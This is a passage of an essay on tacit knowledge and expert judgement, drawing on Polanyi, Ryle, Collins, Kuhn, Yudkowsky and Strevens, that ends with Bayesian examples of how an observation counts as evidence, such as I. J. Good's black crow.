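# Tacit knowledge in expert practice, and whether judging scientific claims takes formal abstraction

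## Tacit knowledge, formal rules and two kinds of judgement

Tacit knowledge is what a person can do or recognise but has not put into words, or cannot. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". Most people can pick out a friend across a crowded station, for example, but hardly anyone can explain how. If they describe the friend's hair, height or nose, the description also fits strangers whom they would never mistake for the friend. Polanyi described how the British police of his day tried to get round this difficulty with a file of slides showing 550 facial characteristics, such as different eyes, lips and chins. A witness chose the ones closest to what he remembered, but the resulting composite picture was still only one clue among others. Even a photograph may not be enough. The atomic spy Klaus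 Fuchs hesitated over pictures of a man suspected of being his accomplice, and recognised him only after seeing a film of him walking.

Much professional skill is tacit. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but Polanyi points out that the list is useless to her until she has learnt to apply it at the bedside. A taxonomist may need years of practice to classify new insects reliably. People trust such experts, often with good reason, even though the experts cannot fully justify their conclusions. It is less clear how far that trust should extend. Somebody may bake, perform surgery or run an experiment superbly without knowing much theory. Judging whether a scientific claim is true might be another skill that people learn through long practice, or it might also require rules, such as those of probability and causal inference, that practice alone does not supply.

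### What "tacit" covers

Explicit knowledge is knowledge set out in words, formulas or diagrams, such as a recipe or a wiring diagram, that others can use without meeting its author. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2001) counts as tacit whatever scientists can pass on by personal contact but have not put, or cannot put, into formulas, diagrams, descriptions or instructions.

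Collins separates five kinds of knowledge that lie between what scientists have not put into words and what they cannot. The first is a trick of the trade that a scientist keeps to himself or that a journal has no room to print. The second arises in new and difficult experiments when two laboratories attend to different variables, so that one group doesn't think to mention something and the other doesn't think to ask about it. The third can be conveyed by pointing, demonstrating or letting a visitor feel something, but not by description. The fourth is a habit that affects the result without the experimenter realising it, and a visitor may pick it up without either of them noticing. The fifth consists of abilities that people have without knowing how they do it, such as forming acceptable sentences in their native language. Collins leaves open whether anyone will ever be able to explain these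 abilities.

Collins's later book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* reclassifies tacit knowledge into three kinds: things people could describe if someone took the trouble, things the body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle, and things a person knows only through belonging to a society. Under either classification, "tacit" covers anything from a withheld detail to an ability that may never be put into words. When an expert says she cannot explain her judgement, it is still unclear which kind of tacit knowledge she is using, and she may not know herself.

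### Knowing how and knowing that

Philosophers have an older, similar distinction. Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, attacked the view that acting intelligently means consulting true propositions and then acting on them. In his best-known example, a clever chess player gives a stupid one every rule, maxim and trick he can think of, and the stupid player memorises them all. He may still play badly, because he may not see that a maxim fits the position, or he may see it and not know how to apply it. A further maxim about applying maxims would not help, since he would have to apply that one too.

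Ryle thought that reasoning worked in the same way. In his example, a pupil understands the premises and conclusion of an argument but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this but still does not see that the conclusion follows. No number of extra statements will help, because he lacks the ability to infer some facts from others. So for Ryle, knowing a rule of logic is being able to reason in accordance with it. A sharp pupil may argue well without having heard of formal logic, just as someone may cook well without having considered a general proposition about cooking.

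According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, Ryle's position that knowing how and knowing that are distinct kinds of knowledge has been the received view among philosophers. This differs from a claim about what people can put into words, though the two are easily confused. Ryle believed that one can always, in principle, explain why a skilled person tends to succeed. He also rejected the suggestion that a chess player who has never formulated a maxim must know it "implicitly", because he didn't think the skill consisted of unspoken facts. A cook who writes down how she makes a sauce makes some of her tacit knowledge explicit, but this doesn't change the kind of knowledge she has in knowing how to make it.

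He did leave a modest place for written rules. They belong in manuals for novices, who need them, but people who have learnt the practice no longer think about them. If this is also true of scientific judgement, then training in formal rules is at most a stage on the way to competence.

### Formal abstraction

Most explicit knowledge, such as a bread recipe, is about a particular subject. A formal abstraction is a rule stated without reference to any particular subject. A simple example is that a large sample is a better guide than a small one, whatever the sample contains.

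Suppose a merchant sells seed of which exactly half will sprout. A gardener who sows ten seeds has about one chance in six of seeing seven or more come up, and she might well conclude that the seed is better than it is. If she sows a hundred, her chance of seeing seventy or more come up is about one in 25,000. The typical gap between the share in the sample and the true share is √(p(1 − p)/n), where *p* is the true share and *n* is the size of the sample. The gap is about 16 percentage points for ten seeds and 5 for a hundred. She has to sow four times as many seeds to halve it.

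The arithmetic is the same for seeds, patients who recover or bolts that fail. A causal diagram, in which arrows show which things influence which, is equally general, since the same pattern of arrows may describe a drug trial or a tax. But the rule about samples requires each draw to be random and independent of the others. The gardener needs to know something about seeds and sacks to tell whether her hundred seeds are a fair draw and did not all come from the damp end of the sack.

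An abstraction of this kind can also be a skill in Ryle's sense. Someone who has never seen the formula may still distrust a verdict based on ten seeds, while a student who can recite it may forget to apply it when a friend recommends a restaurant after one good dinner. There are therefore three separate questions: whether a rule is correct, whether a person can state it, and whether that person's judgements conform to it.

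### Feedback

Feedback is information about whether an action or judgement was right. It is good when it is quick, clear and frequent.

A baker who tastes every loaf gets good feedback. If the dough was too wet or the oven too cool, she finds out the same morning, and she can change one thing the next day and taste again. Over a few thousand loaves, she has thousands of chances to correct herself, and her bread can improve even if her theory of why is wrong.

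An assessor might interview job applicants and recommend some of them without ever learning how they did in the job. After a few thousand interviews he has had as much practice as the baker and may feel just as sure of his judgement, but he has never found out when he was wrong. Reports from the employer would not be enough to fix this. They would arrive a year or two late, and they would reflect the quality of the manager and luck as well as the recruit's ability. They would also cover only the people he had recommended, so he would never learn whether some of the applicants he turned away might have done better.

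A long career, then, may provide a lot of experience but almost no feedback. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that people gain expertise from experience only if the feedback is immediate and accurate and the task is predictable. Careers are much less regular than ovens, which mostly behave the same way from day to day.

Ryle's account of training depends, more than he acknowledges, on learners being able to see their mistakes. He distinguishes drill, which produces blind habits, from training, which produces skills that a person uses intelligently. A recruit learning to shoot or read a map becomes a judge of his own performance because he learns what mistakes are and how to correct them. But an assessor of scientific claims cannot see his mistakes the way a recruit sees a missed target, so it is hard to say what would turn his habits into a skill.

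### Doing the work, and judging claims

Discussions of expertise often fail to distinguish three tasks: doing the work, judging claims inside one's own field, and judging claims outside it. The baker may face all three in a week. She makes bread, and she has to decide whether to believe a colleague who tells her that a longer, colder rise gives a better crust. She also reads that people who eat wholemeal bread have fewer heart attacks, and customers ask her whether it is true.

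The baker's skill at the oven does not automatically equip her to answer even the question about the crust. Weinstein (1993), in *What is an expert?*, argues that performative expertise, the capacity to perform a skill well, is logically distinct from epistemic expertise, the capacity to give strong justifications for a range of claims in a domain. Ryle had earlier noticed that a person may know how to behave without being able to counsel anyone else, because counselling also takes the abilities to abstract, to express and to impress. Still, the baker has much to help her judge the crust, since she knows what a good one is like and can try the longer rise for a week and taste the result.

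The baker gets almost no such feedback about whether wholemeal bread affects the risk of heart attacks. She cannot see her customers' arteries, and if one of them falls ill in ten years, she will not learn whether the bread played a part. People who choose wholemeal may also smoke less or exercise more, and handling dough has not taught her how to allow for those differences.

Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, defines a field by a set of questions. An expert in the field has enough of the relevant evidence to answer those questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. Experts can still be wrong. Newton was an expert on the physics of his day, although many of his views were mistaken. A person can also be an expert on one set of questions and a layman on the next, and can easily fail to notice the change. Ballantyne recalls the skilled Athenians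 questioned by Socrates, who mistook success in their own crafts for wisdom about other important things. His modern example is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes, one for chemistry and one for his campaign against atomic weapons, and later asserted that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When medical researchers tested the claim and rejected it, Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science.

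It is not always easy to tell whether a question falls inside an expert's field. Ballantyne calls a question "hybridized" when answering it takes evidence or techniques from two or more fields. One example is what caused the extinction that ended the Cretaceous, to which palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers can all contribute. The question about wholemeal bread is another. A cardiologist is inside her field when she considers what fibre might do to an artery, but she may be outside it when she considers whether the study allowed properly for smoking. Many scientific claims are mixed in this way, so even a paper in a specialist's own journal can raise questions outside her field.

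### The thesis and the evidence that bears on it

The thesis under test has three parts:

1. Skill can suffice, without theory, where feedback is good.
2. People need formal training to judge well where feedback is poor.
3. Abstractions determine what counts as evidence for a claim.

The claim about good feedback resembles one in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), that the worth of an intuition depends on how predictable the setting is and on the person's chance to learn its regularities. Yudkowsky (2007) argues forcefully for the claim about abstractions in *Outside the Laboratory*, where he compares a scientist who reasons well only at work to a shepherd who can count sheep but not apples.

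A reader could accept some of this and reject the rest. The claim about abstractions concerns which evidence supports which conclusions, so it could be true even if no working scientist had ever heard of the rules. Whether the claim about training is true depends on how well people actually judge. It would be false if untrained judges did well despite poor feedback, or if trained judges did no better than untrained ones, perhaps because they resemble Ryle's pupil, who accepts every rule but cannot use it.

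No single kind of evidence covers all three parts. Philosophical argument can test whether it makes sense to suppose that judgement depends entirely on rules, or not at all. A formal demonstration can prove that the same observation supports a claim under one set of assumptions but not under another. Fieldwork in laboratories and workshops can uncover what people pass on to one another that isn't in the written instructions. Disputes over failed replications can show whether anyone can check the reply that the team repeating the study lacked the skill to get the original result. Records of expert accuracy can show in which occupations experience goes together with being right. Experiments on learning can establish whether people get better at a task without understanding it, and how much of a skill they can put into words for someone else. Teaching experiments can show whether a rule learned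 in one subject helps students with a problem in another. Researchers can also score judgements of scientific claims directly, by asking people to predict which published findings will hold up and then repeating the studies.

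## The arguments for unwritten judgement and for explicit rules of evidence

### Attending from clues to a whole

Polanyi came to the idea of tacit knowledge through science rather than crafts. *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) argues that no set of rules explains how scientists hit on good ideas, and that scientists have no firm rules for confirming or refuting them. Polanyi thought that discovering and testing ideas depend on the same ability, though many people would expect testing to be more orderly, and he looked to perception for a model of that ability.

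Polanyi described tacit knowing as attending from clues to the whole that they make up. For example, when a woman moves her finger towards her face, its image on her retina grows, but the finger seems to stay the same size. If she watches it through a pinhole in a sheet of paper, it seems to swell as it approaches, because the paper hides the surroundings she had been using as clues without attending to them. She also relies on signals from her eye muscles and inner ear that she couldn't attend to if she tried. Polanyi called her awareness of all these clues "subsidiary" and her awareness of the finger "focal".

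Someone using a stick to feel his way in the dark at first notices jerks against his palm, but with practice he feels the tip of the stick touching things. The process can also reverse, as when a pianist concentrates on his fingers and finds he can't play. This may be why experts describe their methods so badly. To report the clues they rely on, they have to look at them, and then they are no longer using them in the ordinary way. Medical students struggle for weeks before they can make out the shapes in a lung X-ray. Polanyi believed that Kepler discovered the planets' elliptical paths by a much harder feat of the same kind.

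Polanyi's best-known example is the bicycle. A rider who begins to tip to the left has to steer to the left. Polanyi gave the rule that the radius of the curve, *r*, should be proportional to *v*²/α, where *v* is the speed and α is the angle of imbalance. This follows from mechanics, because the turn balances the lean when *v*²/*r* = *g* tan α, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and tan α is nearly equal to α for small angles. A cyclist travelling at 5 metres per second who tips by 5 degrees therefore needs a curve with a radius of about 29 metres. Doubling the angle roughly halves the radius, to about 14 metres, while doubling the speed instead quadruples it, to about 117 metres.

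Hardly any cyclist knows the formula for balancing a bicycle, and a beginner who memorizes it will still fall off. A rider may even have a completely wrong idea of how she stays up. Polanyi inferred that a formula is useless until someone has a tacit grasp of how to apply it, and therefore that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable".

The bicycle example shows that people can have a skill without knowing the theory behind it, and can also know the theory without having the skill. But a cyclist who steers the wrong way finds out within a second or two, whereas a scientist with a wrong feeling about a theory may never find out. Polanyi's experimental evidence has the same limitation. The psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock after those syllables,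 though they couldn't say which ones they were. Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the finding for some years before he accepted it. People can evidently learn a valid cue, a feature that reliably accompanies the outcome, without being able to name it, but in this experiment the shocks gave them immediate feedback.

Polanyi claimed only that scientific intuition has a chance of guessing right. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, recalls two episodes that suggest this chance varies a good deal. The physicist Robert Millikan threw out many runs when measuring the charge on the electron, without giving a substantial reason, and his figure was closer to the modern value than it would have been with them. When chemists announced "cold fusion", a nuclear reaction at room temperature, many laboratories reported replicating it, then withdrew most of those reports. Taber points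 out that one can tell good instincts from bad ones in such cases only afterwards, from other people's work elsewhere.

### Rules that need further rules

Ryle argued more generally that acting intelligently cannot always require considering a rule first. A person can choose a rule well or badly, so she would first have to consider another rule about choosing rules, and so on, and she would never act. Ryle compared this to borrowing, which would be impossible if nobody had any money to begin with. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, gives the example of instructions that call for a screwdriver. The reader has to know what a screwdriver is and how to use one. If that always took a second set of instructions, the second set would take a third.

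The pupil in Ryle's address who accepts the premises but can't see that the conclusion follows comes from *What the Tortoise said to Achilles*, a dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895. It concerns a short argument from Euclid:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides are equal to each other.

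In Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", the Tortoise accepts premises A and B but not the conclusion Z, and challenges Achilles to force him, by logic, to accept it. Achilles asks him to grant C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C and has Achilles write it in his notebook, but still does not accept Z. Achilles then needs him to grant D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Some months later, Achilles has written down a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise tells him that there are several million more to come.

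Lewis Carroll's Tortoise accepts every line Achilles writes in his notebook but doesn't draw the conclusion, and each new line only gives him something else to accept. A student could likewise accept a rule of probability and the results of a drug trial without changing her opinion of the drug. So part of judging evidence must be an ability rather than a statement. Applying this to science in general, Ryle thought of a scientist as primarily someone who knows how to decide certain sorts of questions, and only secondarily as someone who knows a lot of facts. He also thought that teachers had to instil scientific method through exercises, examples and criticism, and could not hand it over as information.

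However, the regress shows only that judgement can't consist entirely of written rules, which is less than Ryle wanted to prove. Once a person can draw some inferences, a new rule may still help her to draw others that she would have got wrong. Achilles can't persuade the Tortoise by adding rules, but a student who has never thought about sample size may change her mind as soon as someone explains it to her. Ryle's further claim, that rules help only the half-trained, doesn't follow from the regress. He supports it with examples such as chess and cooking, in which people soon find out how well they have done.

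Other philosophers have questioned the regress. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, one version assumes that people must contemplate a fact before they can use it. Carl Ginet observed in 1975 that someone who turns the knob and pushes the door to leave a room is using her knowledge that this will open it, without saying so to herself. Jason Stanley has argued that Ryle faces a regress of his own, because if using knowledge of a fact is an action that takes know-how, then using know-how should be one too. These replies allow that skilled people may follow rules they never recite, but they give no reason to think that anyone could become skilled just by memorising the rules.

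### Learning from solved problems

If judgement is partly an ability, scientists have to learn it. In his 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn argued that students do this by working through standard solved problems, which he called exemplars, until they can see a new problem as like one they have met before. Physics students often read a chapter, feel that they have understood it perfectly, and then cannot do the problems at the end. They know that force equals mass times acceleration, but they have to write this law in one form for a falling stone, in another for a pendulum, and in a third, which looks hardly related, for a pair of linked oscillators.

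He thought scientists had extended their knowledge in the same way. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope picks up just enough speed to climb to the same height on another, and he learned to see a swinging pendulum as a similar case. Christiaan Huygens then treated a solid swinging body as a set of Galileo's simple pendulums joined together. Daniel Bernoulli found a way to treat water flowing out of a tank like Huygens's pendulum. None of them had a rule that specified in advance what these cases had in common.

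Kuhn's account fits a specialist's work within her own field, including her quick sense that a proposed solution is the wrong sort of thing. It also suggests where that sense might fail. A physicist who has studied many problems about pendulums and tanks may have no exemplar for a diet study in which the healthier people had chosen to eat wholemeal bread. She may well liken it to a familiar problem that it doesn't resemble. Students discover such mistakes because their teachers know the answers to textbook problems, but nobody yet knows the answers to the questions researchers are arguing about.

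### Whether anyone could write it down

In 2001, Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived the debate about Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. They argued that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is the case. They argued this partly from grammar. The sentence "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle" has much the same structure as "Hannah knows where to buy a bicycle", and the second plainly means that she knows a fact. On their analysis, quoted in Bzdak's *On Amnesia and Knowing-How* (2008), Hannah must know of some way of riding that it is a way for her to ride, and she must think of this fact under a "practical mode of presentation".

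Stanley and Williamson require that a person grasp the relevant fact practically, because someone can know the fact and still be unable to act on it. A learner might watch a swimmer while her instructor tells her, correctly, that this is a way in which she could swim too. She believes him, but if she falls into the pool she may still drown. On their view, she knows the fact but doesn't yet grasp it practically. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that this doesn't solve the problem, and other critics suspect that "practical" grasp is just know-how under another name. Carlotta Pavese has tried to make the idea less mysterious by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task down into steps that the machine can already carry out.

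Bzdak's own objection comes from Henry M., a patient with severe amnesia who got better at new manual tasks although he couldn't remember practising them. It is hard to say which fact he had learned. On the other side, the speed of skilled action doesn't rule out knowledge of facts. *Skill* quotes Stanley's example of a baseball outfielder, who raises his mitt automatically as the ball approaches. His knowledge of when to raise it still looks like knowledge of a fact.

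This dispute doesn't settle whether an expert could write her knowledge down. If Stanley and Williamson are right, Hannah knows a fact about a way of riding a bicycle, but she may be able to identify that way only by riding that way. If Ryle is right, an experienced chemist's feel for a suspicious result might be just as hard to explain to a colleague.

Collins's threefold division is more useful here because he asks what people could put into words in principle. He calls the three kinds "relational" (what people could spell out with a bit more effort), "somatic" (what depends on the body) and "collective" (what belongs to a society). Balancing on a bicycle is somatic, though Collins remarks that a robot with much faster reactions than ours might ride by Polanyi's formula, so the knowledge is less deeply tacit than it first appears. Cycling through city traffic is collective, because it also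 takes a feel for local conventions about who gives way. Collins holds that nobody could make collective knowledge fully explicit.

Taber doesn't think relational knowledge is tacit for anyone, since the person who has it could state it and the person who lacks it is simply ignorant. He also finds Collins's claim about collective knowledge too bold, because if people can detect the cues for how to behave in a setting, somebody might in principle identify those cues and write them down.

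A biologist's distrust of a new paper might draw on both relational and collective tacit knowledge. She may know that one of the reagents often fails but not have thought to mention it, and her colleagues could learn this by asking her. She may also have picked up, over years of conferences and conversations, a sense of which groups' results tend to last. She could be wrong about both. Collins's categories concern how far she could explain her distrust, and a judgement is no more likely to be right because it rests on collective knowledge, which is harder to explain.

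### Yudkowsky's case for knowing why the rules work

In *Outside the Laboratory*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality, starts from the saying that scientists outside the laboratory are no wiser than anyone else. He doubts that this is literally true, but thinks it is true enough to be alarming. He imagines a shepherd who has learned that if seven sheep go out and then eight more, fifteen had better come back, or he will get no dinner. Because dinner is his only reason for saying fifteen, the shepherd has no reason to think that seven apples and eight apples also make fifteen, and one would suspect that he doesn't really understand counting.

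Yudkowsky next imagines an economist with a doctorate who buys a lottery ticket every week. She has studied expected utility, which means weighing the value of each outcome by its probability. A £2 ticket with a one in ten million chance of winning £10 million, for example, is worth £1 on average. Yudkowsky wonders whether she understands the theory or has only learned some algebra. He also recalls the physicist Richard Feynman's account of students who had memorised a statement about light reflected from "a medium with an index", but did not realise that water was such a medium. They could answer a question about Brewster's angle, the angle at which reflected light is completely polarised, but had nothing to say when Feynman told them to look at the water.

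Ryle distinguished the "museum-possession" of knowledge from its "workshop-possession", and described a man who, like these students, can recite what he has learned but cannot use it. The man knows a list of road distances by heart, including the one from Oxford to Henley, but cannot work out from it how far Oxford is from a village near Henley. Ryle and Yudkowsky both think that a person who can only recite something doesn't properly know it. Ryle's remedy is practice and correction, while Yudkowsky wants people to understand why the rule works, because he thinks they can then use it on apples as well as sheep.

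Yudkowsky then applies the idea to experiments. A competent scientist knows how to assign subjects to treatments at random, keep the people judging the outcome from knowing who received which treatment, and check whether the result is significant at the 0.05 level, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a difference less than one time in twenty. She may do all this because journals demand it or because her teachers did it, but for Yudkowsky the real reason is that her beliefs can reliably match the world only if the world has affected her. When she looks down at her shoelaces, light bounces off them into her eyes, and her brain state then depends on whether they are tied. A clinical trial is a more elaborate way of making her beliefs depend on the facts.

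Suppose this scientist also believes in a world of spirits. She admits she has no evidence, but says observation could never disprove it. Yudkowsky concludes that she does not know why people have to look at things. If she replies that the spirits spoke to her in her heart, she is claiming that they affected her, so her experience is an observation like any other. She then has to ask how much more probable that experience would be if there were spirits than if there were none, and whether the difference is enough to outweigh the initial improbability of her belief. Yudkowsky says he would also begin to wonder about her opinions in her own field, at least on questions that overwhelming evidence hasn't already settled.

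Yudkowsky makes two claims, and the evidence for them is very different. The first is that the rules of probability hold in every subject, whatever any scientist thinks. The second is that many scientists have learned experimental method as a ritual. This is a claim about psychology, and he supports it only with imagined cases and Feynman's anecdote. Even the shepherd counts his sheep correctly, and a ritual may be good enough where somebody soon notices a mistake.

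### Whether apprenticeship already teaches it

In *Do Scientists Already Know This Stuff?*, Yudkowsky answers a commenter, "poke", who thought he had underrated scientific training. Poke wrote that scientists spend a great deal of time learning to create relevant hypotheses, and that if traditional descriptions of science leave this out, the fault is in the descriptions and not the science.

Yudkowsky admits that he never served a scientific apprenticeship. But he sees professional scientists making the mistakes he made at eighteen, and infers that nobody had warned them either. His main example is the physicist Roger Penrose, who attributes consciousness to quantum gravity. Penrose's idea is testable, since it implies that researchers should be able to find a certain quantum state in neurons. Yudkowsky objects that accepting it would not help anyone anticipate anything about the experience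 of seeing red. He thinks scientists learn to ask whether a hypothesis is testable, but no standard lesson warns them against ideas that only feel like explanations.

Yudkowsky also mentions experts who tell the media in great detail what life will be like in 2050. Each added detail makes such a story less probable, even if more convincing. If a forecast contains ten details, and each has a 90% chance of being right given the ones before it, the whole forecast has only a 35% chance. Psychologists identified this mistake, the conjunction fallacy, only a few decades ago, so he doubts that learning to avoid it could have become part of the usual apprenticeship. In his view, professional scientists instead get some classes on statistical significance and training in the standard techniques of their field.

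He concedes that great scientists often have several great students, and that they may be passing on skills they can't describe. But he doesn't regard this as part of normal scientific training, and he takes the mentors' failure to write their guidance down as a sign that nobody understands it well.

That last step assumes that Polanyi is wrong, since a cyclist who doesn't know the formula may still ride well. Yudkowsky also asks whether anyone remembers a warning "in so many words", but people might well learn the skills the commenter had in mind without one. Penrose's views don't show that nobody warned him, because people can learn a rule and then fail to use it, as in Yudkowsky's own example of the shepherd. The conjunction fallacy is his best case, because mentors can't have warned explicitly against a mistake that nobody had identified. Even so, some of them might have avoided it in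 their own work, as Ryle's sharp pupil avoids bad arguments without having heard of formal logic. The commenter was also talking about how scientists come up with hypotheses, whereas most of Yudkowsky's examples concern which ones they believe. Settling the matter would require looking at what apprentices learn.

### Other reasons for odd beliefs

Yudkowsky infers from a scientist's belief in spirits that she doesn't understand why experiments work. That inference is itself a claim about evidence, so his own standard applies to it. Suppose that 40% of scientists who lack this understanding hold some odd belief, and that 30% of those who have it do too. Someone who thought a scientist equally likely to have or lack the understanding, and then learned that she believed in spirits, should raise the chance that she lacks it only from 50% to 57%. Whatever the real figures are, the inference is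 strong only if scientists who understand experiments rarely have odd beliefs. Yudkowsky offers no evidence of that, and there are at least three reasons to doubt it.

People may apply a principle in one area of their lives and not in another. A scientist might understand why experiments work and never think of applying this to the religion she grew up with. If Yudkowsky says that she doesn't truly understand a principle unless she uses it everywhere, his conclusion becomes true by definition, and it gives nobody a reason to doubt her work in the laboratory, where she does use it.

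She may also have little incentive to be careful. A rival may expose a mistake in her experiment, but a belief in spirits does her no harm and may please her family. The economist's lottery ticket costs her £2. If she enjoys a week of daydreaming about the prize, buying it may even be consistent with expected utility, which concerns what people value, not only money.

Yudkowsky himself provides the third explanation, in *Science Isn't Strict Enough*. The social rules of science allow researchers to favour any hypothesis that experiments haven't ruled out, so long as they try to test it and accept the result. This is a sensible policy for a community that doesn't trust anyone to decide in advance which ideas are worth testing. Probability theory is much stricter. In his example, 1% of women at a routine screening have breast cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and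 10% of women without it. Among 10,000 women there will be 80 true positives and 990 false ones, so a woman with a positive result has a 7.5% chance of having cancer. Neither her pessimism nor the test's uncertainty justifies a different figure.

Another commenter, Nick Tarleton, described the mistake as having a private standard as lax as the social one. A scientist who believes in spirits because nobody has disproved them could be making this mistake. She knows why people have to look, but she treats the lack of a disproof as permission to believe, so she needs a different lesson than the shepherd does.

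One could try to tell these explanations apart by questioning her. If she keeps her beliefs in compartments, she should be able to design a decent test for spirits when asked. If she has had no reason to be careful, offering her a large bet might make her careful. If her standards are lax, she may readily agree that spirits are improbable. She would have no idea how to begin designing a test only if she had learned experiments as a ritual. The same rival explanations apply to forecasters who are well calibrated only in their own field.

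### Strevens on why private belief may not matter

The philosopher Michael Strevens doubts that scientists need to reason especially well in private. In *The Iron Rule of Explanation*, a chapter of his book *The Knowledge Machine* (2020), he attributes the success of modern science to a rule requiring scientists to settle all their arguments by empirical tests. To test two hypotheses against each other, they must find an experiment or measurement with a possible outcome that only one of them, together with its supporting assumptions, can explain.

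He illustrates this with two imaginary scientists of around 1830. Professor Capulet thinks heat is a fluid called caloric, and admires the theory's exact mathematics. Professor Montague thinks heat is the motion of small particles, and likes the range of things this explains. The evidence at the time isn't enough to decide between them. Capulet points out that the sun's heat crosses empty space, where there are no particles to move. Montague suggests the heat turns into rays and back, which Capulet considers a desperate excuse. They agree to put a pane of glass in the path of heat crossing a vacuum. Rays should go through with almost no delay, but the glass should stop a fluid or at least slow it down.

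If the glass makes no difference, Capulet can still say that caloric passes easily through glass. She is rejecting an auxiliary hypothesis, an assumption about apparatus, sample or analysis that scientists must make before a result can count for or against a theory. Although the two of them disagree about what the last experiment showed, they can agree to test her suggestion by stacking up more panes.

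Strevens calls this "a rule for doing rather than thinking", because it doesn't tell anyone what to believe. Ambition and dislike can be as useful to science as good judgement if scientists can win only by producing data. Andrew Schally needed brain tissue from 160,000 pigs to extract less than a milligram of one hormone, and his rivalry with Roger Guillemin helped keep him going. Some physicists searching for the Higgs boson hoped to confirm the Standard Model of particle physics and others hoped to overturn it, but both groups thought the same experiment was worth doing. By the same reasoning, a colleague's belief in spirits would do no harm if she kept it out of the argument.

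Strevens took from Kuhn the idea that scientists work harder when nobody questions the rules. But Kuhn thought that each research programme has its own rules, and that the scientists within it can't conceive of alternatives. Strevens thinks that a single rule covers physics, microeconomics and molecular genetics. In his view, scientists can imagine breaking it, as chess players can imagine a different game, but they follow it because they want to do science.

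Yudkowsky agrees in *Science Isn't Strict Enough* that science can progress as long as most scientists change their minds when the evidence is unmistakable, and that this is enough to support a civilisation. But he thinks it wastes decades, and that individuals can do better by reasoning carefully from weaker evidence. Strevens acknowledges that data are useless until somebody interprets them, and that his rule contains no instructions for doing so. His account may explain how a field reaches the right answer after twenty years of experiments, but a doctor who reads about a new trial and has a patient to treat this week needs some way to judge the evidence that already exists.

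### What each side predicts

If Polanyi, Ryle and Kuhn are right, scientists who work only from written instructions should often fail at tasks that others manage after spending time with a skilled colleague. Experienced specialists should judge claims in their own field better than outsiders who know more statistics, even when the specialists can't give their reasons. Lessons in formal rules should do little to improve the judgement of people who already know the subject. Skill should also transfer poorly to unfamiliar kinds of problem, so a good physicist need not be a good judge of medical trials.

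If Yudkowsky is right, long experience without good feedback is likely to produce people who are confident and often wrong. Students who learn a rule of probability in one subject should also judge better in another, if they understand why the rule works. People who use such rules should be fairly good at telling which published findings will hold up, including findings outside their own specialities. But if the commenter's objection is right, explicit teaching should make little difference to working scientists, because they will already have absorbed what they need.

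If Strevens is right, competent scientists will disagree widely about an unsettled claim, and new experiments will bring them closer to agreement much more than further argument will. If judges could regularly tell from the published evidence alone which results would hold up, that would count against his view that interpreting evidence is largely subjective.

Some of these predictions are compatible, since Polanyi could be right about how people carry out experiments and Yudkowsky about how they ought to judge the results. Polanyi's view would be harder to defend if experts did no better than novices wherever outcomes stayed hidden. If students passed a course in probability and then judged a newspaper report no better than before, that would count against Yudkowsky. He could reply that they had learned a procedure without understanding the rule behind it, so a fair test has to measure whether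 students understand a rule separately from whether they use it.

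## How an abstraction settles what an observation is evidence for

In several examples from probability theory and causal inference, the same observations support different conclusions depending on how they arose. These examples are relevant to the claim that abstractions determine what counts as evidence.

### A black crow as evidence against "all crows are black"

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an observation should change someone's confidence in a claim. It is simplest in terms of odds. A claim with a 75% chance of being true, for example, has odds of 3 to 1. If H is the claim and E is the observation, then

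P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the odds on the claim after the observation, and the first bracket is the odds before it. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A positive result in Yudkowsky's breast cancer example has a likelihood ratio of 8, so odds of 1 to 99 become 8 to 99, which is the 7.5% probability he reached by counting women.

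An observation supports a claim only if the likelihood ratio is above 1, and it can fit the claim perfectly without meeting this condition. In *The White Shoe Is a Red Herring* (1967), the statistician I. J. Good used this fact to attack the seemingly obvious principle that an instance of a generalisation always supports it. He imagined people who know that they live in one of two worlds. One world has 100 black crows, no other crows and a million other birds. The other has 1,000 black crows, one white crow and a million other birds. Somebody picks a bird at random from their world, and it is a black crow.

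In the world where all crows are black, the chance of picking a black crow is 100 in 1,000,100. In the world with the white crow, it is 1,000 in 1,001,001, about ten times as high. If the two worlds seemed equally likely beforehand, picking a black crow lowers the chance that all crows are black from 50% to about 9%.

This happens because crows are much rarer in the world where they are all black. Good separated the observation into two parts. Learning that the bird is a crow favours the world with the white crow by a factor of ten. Learning that this crow is black favours the all-black world, but only by a factor of 1.001, since nearly all the crows in the other world are black too. Someone who had gone looking for a crow and then noted its colour would have learned only the second part, so for her the same bird would be very slight evidence that all crows are black.

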